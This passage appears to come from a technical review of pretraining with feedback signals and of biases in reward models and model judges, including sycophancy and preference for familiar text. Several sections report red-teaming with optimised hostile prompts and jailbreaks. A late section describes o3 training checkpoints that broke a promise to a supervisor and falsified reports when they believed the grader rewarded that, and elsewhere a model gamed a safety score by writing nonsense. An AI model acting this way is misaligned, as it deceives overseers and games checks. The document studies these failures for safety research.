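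| Avoid personal information | 1.95 million documents | Names, addresses, passwords and similar items that a detector finds |
| Follow Python's style guide | 1.5 million Python files | Style violations that a code checker finds in a line |

A document consists of segments s₁ to sₙ, which are sentences or lines of code. Let R(s) be the reward of segment s, t a threshold, and log p(sᵢ) the log-likelihood of sᵢ given everything before it. For each document, the methods maximise the following quantities.

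| Method | Quantity |
|---|---|
| Ordinary likelihood | Σᵢ log p(sᵢ) |
| Filtering | Σᵢ log p(sᵢ) if the document's average reward is above t, otherwise 0 |
| Conditional training | log p(c₁, s₁, …, cₙ, sₙ) |
| Unlikelihood | Σ log p(sᵢ) over segments with a reward above t, plus α Σ log(1 − p(token)) over the tokens of all other segments |
| Reward-weighted regression | Σᵢ log p(sᵢ) exp(R(sᵢ)/β) |

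They also tried a variant of reward-weighted regression that subtracts an estimate of the expected reward before weighting each token.

In conditional training, cᵢ is a control token placed before each segment. It marks the segment "good" if the segment's reward reaches the threshold and "bad" otherwise. The model trains on the marked text with the ordinary likelihood objective. At inference, the prompt starts with the good token, and the model generates a likely continuation of text marked good.

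To see the marker's effect in the bleach example, suppose a scorer marks 95% of the useful answers, A and D, as good, but also marks 10% of B and C as good. A model that fits the marked data perfectly would give these probabilities.

| Answer | No marker | After the good marker | After the bad marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, warning | 0.20 | 0.662 | 0.014 |
| B, bad advice | 0.30 | 0.105 | 0.379 |
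| C, another question | 0.48 | 0.167 | 0.606 |
| D, broken English | 0.02 | 0.066 | 0.001 |

The model still learns how often people recommend mixing bleach with vinegar, but it can now keep that knowledge separate from what it writes after the good marker. A filter with the same error rates would produce the same probabilities as the middle column, but it would discard 71% of these texts, and the model would learn nothing from them about language or the world. Both methods retain the scorer's mistakes, so bad advice still makes up a tenth of the answers.

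Ideally, reward-weighted regression instead multiplies each text's frequency in the data by exp(R/β), just as reward training multiplies the reference model's probabilities by that factor. This correction can be weak. With a toxicity reward from −1 to 0 and β at 1, a sentence that the classifier is certain is toxic still counts 37% as much as a harmless one.

### What conditional training achieved

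To measure unwanted text, Korbak and colleagues drew 4,096 samples from each model without a prompt and scored them. The average toxicity score was 0.0141 for ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 for conditional training, which is 92% lower. The score was still falling at the end of training, so more data might have lowered it further.

The same scorers labelled the training data and scored the results, so a model could have learned to avoid the abuse that the toxicity classifier recognises while still producing kinds that the classifier misses.

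They measured general ability by KL divergence from GPT-3, assuming that a small model closer to GPT-3 is more capable. Conditional training had the best combination of low toxicity and low divergence. For the other two goals, no method beat it on both measures at once. Filtering produced better-styled code, but it reduced ability more than any other method on both code and personal information. Reward-weighted regression reduced unwanted text only slightly and still reduced ability considerably. The results of unlikelihood training depended heavily on the task.

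Conditional training did slightly better than ordinary pretraining at predicting the last word of a passage, and nearly as well on language-understanding tests after fine-tuning. Its disadvantage was clearer on programming problems, where it did worse than ordinary pretraining and no better than filtering or the reward-weighted methods. Its output was also a little less varied.

Korbak and colleagues then tested whether feedback could be introduced later, by applying the feedback methods to ordinary models for only the last 50% or 10% of training. For personal information, conditional training scored 0.0013 when used from the start, 0.0018 when used from halfway, and 0.0023 when used for only the last tenth. Even a tenth is more than in the fine-tuning runs they cite, which used between 0.1% and 1.6% of the training budget.

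This comparison favours early feedback partly because a model that starts earlier also gets more of it. It doesn't show whether one billion judged tokens would help more at the beginning than at the end. It also provides little evidence about reinforcement learning from human feedback. The researchers tried reward training with a KL penalty but left it out because it did worse than the other fine-tuning methods in their setting.

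### Hostile prompts can override the marker

Korbak and colleagues used InstructGPT to search for prompts that would make each model misbehave. InstructGPT started from prompts written by people and wrote new ones in each of ten rounds, using the most successful so far as examples. After ten rounds, the conditionally trained models still did better than ordinary ones on toxicity and personal information, by up to a factor of ten. InstructGPT needed ten rounds to get as much personal information out of the conditionally trained model as it got in one round from a model with feedback only in fine-tuning. But the scores kept getting worse with each round and had not levelled off by the tenth.

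Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, explain why the text in a prompt has so much influence. As in the example of expert pages and tips pages, an ordinary model has to work out from the context what kind of source, f, it is reading:

p(next token | context) = Σ_f p(next token | context, f) × p(f | context)

Whoever writes the context controls the right-hand factor. A marker supplies f directly, but it is in the same text stream as the prompt, so a long hostile prompt may outweigh it.

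To fix this, they gave the control signal its own channel. They divided the training text into segments and described each one using features from inside another language model, Gemma 3, grouped into 844 units. A separate network takes a list of which features are present and passes its output to the network that generates the text. The text cannot change the control signal. They also spliced together segments from different places, so that the earlier text was less useful for predicting what came next and the model had to rely on the features.

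The resulting 3-billion-parameter model responded more strongly to the control signal than comparable open models did to prompts or to steering of their internal activity. It also withstood optimised hostile prompts that defeated those methods. Results were similar at 400 million parameters, compared with a baseline of the same size and training recipe.

Castillo and colleagues also object to binary markers because the developer has to decide what counts as good before pretraining, and changing that decision means pretraining again. Their features avoid this by describing the text without judging it. But somebody still has to choose which features to switch on, and anyone who controlled that choice could presumably steer the model towards harm just as effectively.

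### Rewriting harmful text and teaching refusals

Maini and colleagues combined markers with new text. They used a small classifier and a 7-billion-parameter language model to rate the harm in each pretraining document from 0 to 5, and took the higher rating. They had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite moderately harmful documents to explain the danger or the history. For instance, a page displaying a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. They used the worst documents to generate dialogues in which an assistant declines a harmful request and gives a reason, then turned such dialogues into articles about ethics.

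The table shows how often models complied with harmful requests after pretraining, safety training and the same fine-tuning on school mathematics.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| With rewritten text | 33.6% |
| With refusals as well | 25.1% |
| With articles about ethics as well | 20.0% |

Training only on the safest text made the model less safe. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen harmful patterns doesn't learn how to respond to them. This is compatible with the success of weapons filters, because those filters aim to remove knowledge, while the safety tests in this study measure whether a model is willing to comply, regardless of how good its help is.

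The researchers also inserted a tag meaning "potentially unsafe content" at random places in harmful passages, at about 5% of the positions. The model learns to predict the tag, and the tag's probability tracks harm because a scorer's judgments determined where it appeared in training. The researchers used this probability in a version of beam search called SafeBeam. At each step, SafeBeam discards the half of the partial texts after which the tag is most probable, then keeps the most likely of the remaining texts.

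Adding the tag during pretraining lowered the success rate to about 8%, compared with about 30% when it was added only during fine-tuning. The new data did not lower scores on standard tests of ability. The paper's introduction mentions a modest increase in needless refusals, but a test on 300 harmless requests that sounded harmful found no such increase.

### How early to start

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, tested whether judgments help most when they start at the very beginning of pretraining. They used the same kinds of data and 1.7-billion-parameter models, each trained on 600 billion tokens. For three models, the rewritten text, refusals and tags began after 0%, 20% or 60% of training, with only safe text before that. A fourth model trained only on safe text throughout.

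| Test | Safest starting point |
|---|---|
| Base model, random sampling | 20% or 60% |
| After instruction tuning, random sampling | 20% or 60% |
| After fine-tuning on mathematics, random sampling | About 20% |
| The same three stages with SafeBeam | 0% |
| Optimised attack text, random sampling | No clear difference |
| Optimised attack text, SafeBeam | 20% or 60% |

The model trained only on safe text was the least safe base model under random sampling, which agrees with the earlier result. Starting early did not reduce ability. The average score on seven tests was 37.2% for the earliest start and 35.6% for the start at 60%.

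Sam and colleagues hypothesize that SafeBeam needs a reliable link between the tag and harmful text, and that longer training strengthens this link. They also hypothesize that, under random sampling, a model may benefit from learning the basics of language before training on the safety data. Starting earlier also increases the total amount of safety data, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of timing from the effect of amount, but amount alone doesn't explain why starting later sometimes worked better.

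A start at 60% still leaves 240 billion tokens of training. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) tested a much later start. A language model wrote short first-person comments on about 10% of the pretraining documents, a set that was half harmful and half harmless by amount of text. Each comment judged the preceding passage against a constitution, and a special marker showed that the assistant was speaking. Because these judgments are text, the loss remains ordinary likelihood. One model with 3 billion parameters trained on the comments throughout a run of 500 billion tokens, and another trained on the same comments only in the final stage.

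The late comments had little effect on how well the model followed the constitution and didn't improve its choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas. The early comments improved both. On the dilemmas, the advantage of early comments over late ones grew from about 4 percentage points in a smaller experiment to 19 in the larger one. But late comments worked as well as early ones or better at making the model resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training.

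Tice and colleagues, by contrast, got almost the full benefit from documents about well-behaved AI by adding them at the end of base-model training. Their test questions closely resembled the documents, while the dilemmas Minder and colleagues used did not resemble the comments. Late training may be enough to teach a particular response, such as refusing a harmful request, but not to change how a model chooses in new situations. The early advantage also shrank without later fine-tuning in the same style.

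### A stronger model as rewriter and judge

The methods described so far score or rewrite existing text. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) introduces self-improving pretraining, which uses judgments of the model's own writing during pretraining.

The method splits each document into an opening and the 128 tokens that follow it. A continuation can be the original text, a rewrite by a stronger, post-trained model, or an attempt by the model being trained. A judge, also a stronger model, scores the candidates. In the main experiments, direct preference optimisation then trains the model to prefer the highest-scoring continuation to the lowest. At first the model's attempts are poor and the original or rewritten text usually scores highest, but this changes as the model improves. The method leaves unsafe openings unchanged, so the model is trained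 to follow bad text with a good continuation.

For the main results, Tan and colleagues continued training a 1.4-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and generated 16 continuations of each opening. They trained separate models for quality, factuality and safety. The quality score is how often a judge preferred the model's text to the original Llama's.

| Goal | Original model | After more ordinary pretraining | After self-improving pretraining |
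|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, wins | 50.0% | 49.0% | 86.3% |
| Factuality, average score | 42.3 | 44.0 | 57.6 |
| Safety, average score | 76.9 | 75.5 | 91.1 |

Factuality improved by 36.2% and safety by 18.5% over the original model. Training for one did not improve the other, so a developer who wants both has to reward both. The gains varied between tests. On one version of TruthfulQA's multiple-choice test, the factuality model's score rose only from 22.4% to 27.7%.

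Rewriting contributed nothing to these main results. The quality and factuality experiments did not use a rewriter, and adding rewrites to the safety experiment lowered the safety score from 91.1 to 88.9. Rewrites mattered more when the researchers trained a model from scratch, with one attempt per opening. Wins in the table are again against the original Llama.

| Training from scratch | Wins, ordinary openings | Wins, unsafe openings | Safety score |
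|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 1.3% | 2.4% | 85.2 |
| Rewritten text | 1.6% | 2.4% | 96.7 |
| Better of original and rewrite | 5.3% | 25.8% | 96.4 |
| Better of rewrite and the model's own attempt | 32.4% | 12.1% | 97.5 |

Training on rewrites alone produced most of the improvement in safety, while the judge improved the quality of the text. The safety scores need to be read together with the quality scores because meaningless text rarely contains anything unsafe. When Tan and colleagues trained a model on its own attempts without a judge, it reached a safety score of 99.5 by writing meaningless strings of words and symbols.

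Some of the gain in quality may reflect the judge's biases, because the same model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, judged the text during training and in the final test. With 8 attempts per opening, training with this judge gave a win rate of 84.3%, compared with 72.1% for a smaller judge based on Llama. The difference could also arise because the larger model is a better judge, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. The safety result is more independent, because the Llama judge scored the text in training and GPT-OSS-120B scored it only in the test.

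### The costs of judging a whole corpus

Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective X Training*, use a common estimate of the computation involved:

total = 6 × N × T + 2 × M × S

The new model has N parameters and trains on T tokens. The scorer has M parameters and reads and writes S tokens. By this estimate, having a 7-billion-parameter scorer read every token would take about 1.4 times as much computation as training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on the same text. For a 405-billion-parameter model, scoring would add only about 0.6% to the training computation. Scoring therefore adds proportionally much more computation to small experiments than to training the largest models, and a developer can reuse the scores.

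Self-improving pretraining takes much more computation than ordinary pretraining, because the model has to generate text during training and the judge has to compare the results. Comparing 16 continuations in all possible pairs takes 120 judgments for every 128 tokens, and a corpus of 15 trillion tokens contains about 117 billion 128-token stretches. Tan and colleagues tried comparing every continuation with a single one to save time, but the results were worse. They acknowledge that the method is slower but argue that it may become worthwhile when developers have more computing power than fresh text.

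A second concern is that the largest model in any of these safety experiments had 3 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading assistant. Cui and colleagues provide some evidence from larger models. They had a language model rate documents for qualities such as expertise and factual accuracy, then put a label from "low" to "high" at the start of each document. A 7.5-billion-parameter model trained from scratch this way averaged 48.7% on eight tests of knowledge, mathematics and code, compared with 43.1% for ordinary training. The method also improved results on most tests when they applied it to a 12-billion-parameter model that had already been trained on 18 trillion tokens.

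In these experiments, the labelled models needed up to 2.8 times less computation to reach the same score, including the computation used for labelling. Labelling only the mathematics and code, 15% of the data, worked about as well as labelling everything. The benefit appeared only when the prompt included a label, which suggests that the label itself caused it. But the experiments tested ability, so they don't show whether labels would make a large model safer.

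Scorers also make mistakes, and pretraining repeats each mistake across the corpus. When Cui and colleagues trained a model with written critiques in place of labels, it scored 47.5% on one coding test, below the 49.6% of a model with ordinary training. They attribute this to a rubric designed for general prose, which had no criterion for whether code was correct. Tan and colleagues found that their Llama judge at first preferred continuations that felt complete to ones that fitted the opening, and they had to train it to correct this preference. Maini and colleagues used the higher of two harm ratings to miss as little harmful text as possible, and so accepted more false alarms.

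Finally, many of these methods need an already aligned model, and even that model may need more work before it is suitable. Llama refused to rewrite unsafe text until Tan and colleagues fine-tuned it for the task. They argue that their 1.4-billion-parameter model did more than copy a larger one, because it beat the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on quality and safety. But the judge models had been through post-training and the base version had not, so the small model's gains could still have come from what the judges had learned.

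A judge can also pass on errors from the web if it is instructed to treat web text as accurate. In the factuality experiments, the judge had to assume that the original human text was accurate, although it could also use its general knowledge. If a web page recommended cleaning the bath with bleach and vinegar, the judge could rate a continuation that agreed as accurate and one that warned against the mixture as a contradiction.

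## Checking what the added signal rewards

The people or models that judge text for a reward can pass on particular errors from the web, and they can also have a more general bias towards text that sounds familiar. If they have this bias, the reward partly measures likelihood again.

### Why familiar answers win comparisons

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias. They base the idea on psychological research, which finds that people tend to like what they have met before and to judge text that is easy to read as truer and better. They model the reward as

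r(x) = r_true(x) + α log p(x)

Here r_true(x) is the answer's real quality, p(x) is its probability under the reference model, and α is the strength of the bias. A reward model that predicts people's choices perfectly will reproduce the bias.

The best model under reward training multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β). With the biased reward, this becomes

q\*(x) = p(x)^(1 + α/β) exp(r_true(x)/β) / Z

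Suppose two answers are equally good and the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. An unbiased reward would leave these unchanged. If α equals β, the exponent is 2, so the probabilities become 0.36 and 0.16, which rescale to 0.69 and 0.31. If α is four times β, they become 0.88 and 0.12 after rescaling. As the ratio grows, the model gives almost all its probability to the answer that was already more likely. Researchers call this loss of variety mode collapse. Zhang and colleagues illustrate it with a model that answers five requests for a coffee joke with the same pun on "mugged".

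The bias can also favour a worse answer. The table uses the invented bleach probabilities and rewards, with β at 1.

| Answer | True reward | No bias | α = 1 | α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, warning | +2 | 0.857 | 0.766 | 0.372 |
| B, bad advice | −3 | 0.009 | 0.012 | 0.013 |
| C, another question | −1 | 0.102 | 0.220 | 0.615 |
| D, broken English | +1 | 0.032 | 0.003 | below 0.001 |

When α is 3, the model most often replies with another question, as it did before reward training. The bad advice stays rare only because its true reward is so low.

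To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, they tested whether the difference in average log-likelihood per token predicted which answer people had rated more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with likelihoods from the base version of Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with those from the GLM 4.5 base model. When the difference in likelihood rose from one standard deviation below its average to one above, an answer's chance of being rated more helpful rose by 17 to 19 percentage points.

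These estimates can't go directly into the exponent, because they apply to the average log-likelihood per token and the formula uses the total. For answers of 100 tokens, 0.57 per nat of the average equals 0.0057 per nat of the total. The exponent would then be 1.06 with β at 0.1 and 1.57 with β at 0.01, so the measured bias could be negligible or substantial, depending on the penalty. Part of α may also reflect something that readers are right to want, because the more probable of two equally correct answers may be clearer or better organised.

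In four other preference datasets, the preferred answer was the more probable one in about 52% to 62% of pairs, depending on the dataset and the base model. This is weaker evidence, because the pairs could differ in correctness and some of the judgments came from AI models.

Loss of variety is not inevitable. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models are more varied than the texts they should match, and that fine-tuning on demonstrations can bring variety closer to the target whether a model starts with too much or too little. Zhang and colleagues asked models for several answers with a probability for each, which made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as with an ordinary request. This kind of prompt changes what users receive but doesn't correct the biased reward.

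### Model judges and predictable text

Language models that act as judges tend to overrate their own answers. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared eight models' judgments with human judgments from a dataset of 33,000 conversations, each with answers from two models. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's.

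Wataoka and colleagues suspected that language-model judges favour text they find easy to predict, which usually includes their own. To test this, they sorted pairs of answers by the difference in perplexity. Four of six open models favoured the lower-perplexity answer more strongly than people did, and this changed little when the judge had written the answer itself. Llama 2 and Llama 3 models also favoured such answers more than people did. But the researchers couldn't obtain perplexities from GPT-4, so they couldn't test the explanation on the model with the largest bias.

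Familiarity seems to explain only part of judges' preference for their own texts. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) looked only at the outputs that judges found easiest to predict. Its measure of self-preference, where 1 means no bias, was still 1.48 on a coding test, but just 1.03 on a health test. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) changed only the label naming each text's author. The average score for a judge's own texts fell from 5.16 to 4.60 when the label named another author, although the texts were just as familiar.

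The language of an answer can also affect a judge's preference. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), a judge comparing answers in different languages tended to prefer those with lower perplexity, but the correlation was only about −0.3 to −0.4. The judge still favoured English over Chinese even with the difference in perplexity held fixed.

If judges favor predictable text and post-training makes models write more predictably, training might also strengthen that preference. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested this on two open 7-billion-parameter model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. They had each family's model, at every stage of training, write short stories and then judge 200 pairs of stories by the other family. They measured predictability with the other family's base model.

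After training, OLMo-2's stories were 7% to 9% less surprising per token, and Zephyr's were 24% to 25% less. When judges were asked which story was better, no trained judge's estimated preference for the more predictable story grew by even one percentage point. But with only ten story prompts, the data can't rule out growth of about five points on the pairs that differed most.

This result is compatible with that of Wataoka and colleagues, who compared finished judges with people, while Nik Khah and Bahreini compared trained judges with their own base models. A judge could develop a preference for predictable text in pretraining and keep it unchanged afterwards. OLMo-2's base model slightly preferred the more predictable story, though Zephyr's did not. Writing and judging also depend on different probabilities. Post-training changes the probabilities of the words in a story, and so changes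 what the model writes. A verdict depends on the probability of "A" or "B" after the model has read both stories, and that probability need not change in the same way.

Training did make Zephyr's judges favour longer stories more strongly. When asked which story was more creative, judges in both families became more influenced by length and by which story came first. One Zephyr judge chose a scrambled copy of a story over the original 87% of the time when asked which was more creative, but chose the original 88% of the time when asked which was better. A developer therefore has to test the judge on the exact question it will answer.

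### Length, lists and vague answers

To measure such habits, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, built pairs of answers that differ mainly in one feature. A language model rewrote an answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it, so that both versions had been rewritten. In one pair, the plain version says that exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure, and the jargon version refers to "hemodynamic homeostasis". Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. The researchers compared the majority choice with the choices of four reward models and three large language models acting as judges.

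Reward models chose the answer with a list 89.5% of the time and the wordier answer 60.1% of the time. Across all five features (lists, wordiness, jargon, vagueness and flattery), they disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. Their strong preference for lists wasn't necessarily a mistake, because people liked lists too, and the models disagreed with people least on this feature. On jargon and vagueness, they disagreed in more than half of the cases.

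The reward models may have learned some of these habits from small imbalances in their training data. The people who labelled the data chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one of the two answers had one, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time in the equivalent case. On the rewritten pairs, the features had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices but +0.36 with the reward models' choices.

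Bharadwaj and colleagues then fine-tuned reward models on extra pairs in which the answer with the exaggerated feature was marked as worse. The models' disagreement with people fell only from 39.4% to 32.5%, although the average gap between how often models and people chose the exaggerated version halved, from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points.

Correcting a bias can also create the opposite one. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics. An older model favoured long answers, while several newer ones, trained on data meant to prevent this, penalised them. The newer models sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

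All five also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it began with "I'm not entirely sure". Adding the phrase to the correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6%. Such a reward makes it harder for a developer to train a model to admit that it doesn't know somebody's birthday.

Fein and colleagues also measured how typical a text was of a particular language model, by comparing its probability under that model with its probability under a panel of others. The correlation between this measure and the reward averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but it reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some models, and it could be positive or negative. A reward can therefore favour or penalise a particular model's style, which matters when the reward is used to compare models.

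### When agreement pays

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's belief even when it is false, is more dangerous than wordiness. Fein and colleagues took questions that each reward model could answer correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The reward models then preferred the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. The researchers reduced the length and uncertainty biases by removing one direction from a reward model's internal activity. This failed for sycophancy because it also reduced agreement with users who were right.

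Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when such a reward makes a model more sycophantic. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and divide the reference model's answers into those that agree and those that correct the user. Let M be the average of exp(r/β) within a group. Ideal reward training changes the odds of agreement as follows:

new odds = old odds × M(agree) / M(correct)

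With a high β, this ratio depends mainly on which group has the higher average reward. With a low β, a few answers with very high rewards can matter more. Suppose the reference model agrees half the time and every correction has a reward of 1. Of the agreeing answers, 90% have a reward of 0 and the other 10%, which are especially charming, have a reward of 3. The agreeing answers average 0.3, so the reward seems to favour corrections. With β at 2, agreement falls from 50% to 45%. With β at 0.5, it rises to 85%. Checking average rewards would not reveal this, nor would a trial run with a strong penalty.

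Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting just enough from the reward of agreeing answers to keep agreement at its original level. In this example, with β at 0.5, the amount subtracted would be 0.86. They prove that, of all the ways to prevent an increase in agreement, this one changes the trained model least, but they haven't tested it in training. The method also needs software that can reliably detect agreement with a false belief, and a model might learn to exploit that software's mistakes.

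Researchers tested how often reward models favour answers that agree with a user's mistake. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of questions. The researchers then drew several answers from a model and kept the one with the highest reward. Drawing more answers made the model more sycophantic on questions where the reward favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the rest.

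Raters may prefer agreement because they find it kinder, or because they share the mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the problem could be worse when the person who writes a prompt also rates the answers. If so, having someone else rate them would be an easy improvement.

### Fixing one bias can feed another

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) used a reward model to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, subtracting up to 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens in an answer. Answers became shorter, as intended, but other things changed too.

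| | No length penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length, tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Reward training without the penalty had not changed confidence or accuracy, so the penalty caused the shift, probably because expressing doubt takes extra words and reward models already tend to score confident answers higher. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, so a developer who relied on that test would have thought the correction had worked.

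Lamparth and colleagues prove that this is a general weakness of tests on fixed sets of answers. They construct four cases that differ only in the reference model, with the same test answers, rewards and true answer quality. Removing the bias improves the trained model in some of these cases and harms it in others, so scores on the fixed answers cannot predict which will happen. Tests on the trained model's own answers can reveal whether it improved, provided they measure both quality and the other features that training might exploit. None of the 30 published works that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed reported enough evidence to show that a correction had removed one bias without strengthening another.

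### Models that work for the grader

A model can also learn to pursue the reward itself. As long as the grader, the process that scores answers in training, rewards what developers want, such a model behaves exactly like one that tries to do what developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, distinguished the two aims by changing what models believed about the grader.

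To test whether a model sided with its grader, researchers fine-tuned two copies of it on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were reversed. If both copies wrote code in the style the grader supposedly preferred, the model was siding with the grader. The method mostly gave the right answer on models that the researchers had deliberately trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership.

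They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 from four points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users and leadership, though this trend was strong on some tests and uncertain on others. Their choices between users and leadership changed much less.

In another experiment, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it could finish its task only by breaking the promise.

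| Version of o3 | Broke the promise: grader said to reward finishing the task | Broke the promise: grader said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version behaved more honestly than the early one when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, and far less honestly when it believed the opposite. A second test, on falsifying reports, gave a similar result. These versions had no safety training, so the figures don't describe the released o3, but they show how a model could do well on a safety test by correctly guessing what the test rewards.

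### A proposed check

The proposed procedure below combines these findings, but none of the studies above tested it as a whole. It first checks whether a reward follows desirability or likelihood, then whether training on that reward produced better answers.

Before training, the developer collects pairs of answers matched for prompt, length and formatting, as in the paired test of likelihood. People who know the subject judge which answer is better, and the developer computes each answer's log-likelihood under the reference model. The table shows how often two extreme kinds of reward would give the better answer the higher score.

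| Pairs | Reward that follows desirability | Reward that follows likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Equal likelihood, opposite desirability | near 100% | about 50% |
| Better answer is less probable | near 100% | near 0% |
| Better answer is more probable | near 100% | near 100% |

When the better answer in a pair is also the more probable one, a signal that rewards quality and a signal that rewards likelihood both rank it first, so a high score on an ordinary mixture of pairs may mean little. With 200 pairs in which the better answer is more probable and 200 in which it is less probable, the margin of error for each group is at most about 7 percentage points.

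The conflicting pairs should include some that differ little in quality but greatly in likelihood. With the invented bleach rewards, typicality bias makes the other question (C) score higher than the useful broken English (D) once α exceeds 0.63. The bad advice scores higher than the warning only if α exceeds 12. A developer who tested only the warning against the bad advice could conclude that a badly biased reward was sound.

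Matched pairs are hard to make. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to produce stories that were less predictable but just as good. Asking a model for an improbable story didn't make its stories less predictable, and sampling more randomly produced stories that contradicted themselves. When they read eight pairs without knowing which story was which, they preferred the more predictable one six times. People should therefore check every pair for quality, and a developer may do better to start from human writing.

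After training, people who supplied none of the training data should compare the new model's answers to new prompts with the reference model's, without knowing which model wrote which. Because people also favour familiar text, these raters should answer specific questions, such as whether the advice is correct and safe to follow, and have time to look up the facts. Hurried raters can reward the wrong quality, as OpenAI's labellers did when they preferred summaries copied from the source text.

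The developer should also record changes in the answers' length, use of lists, stated confidence, agreement with mistaken users, and log-likelihood per token under the reference model. If that likelihood has risen but people don't find the answers better, the reward has probably been favouring familiar text. If the reward fails any part of the check, the developer can add the failed pairs to the reward's training data, but should then retrain the language model and repeat the whole check with new pairs, in case the correction has strengthened another bias.

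Even a model that passes may behave well only because it expects a grader to reward good behavior. For models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning, the developer should add a test like the one by Højmark and colleagues, which changes what the model believes the grader wants.
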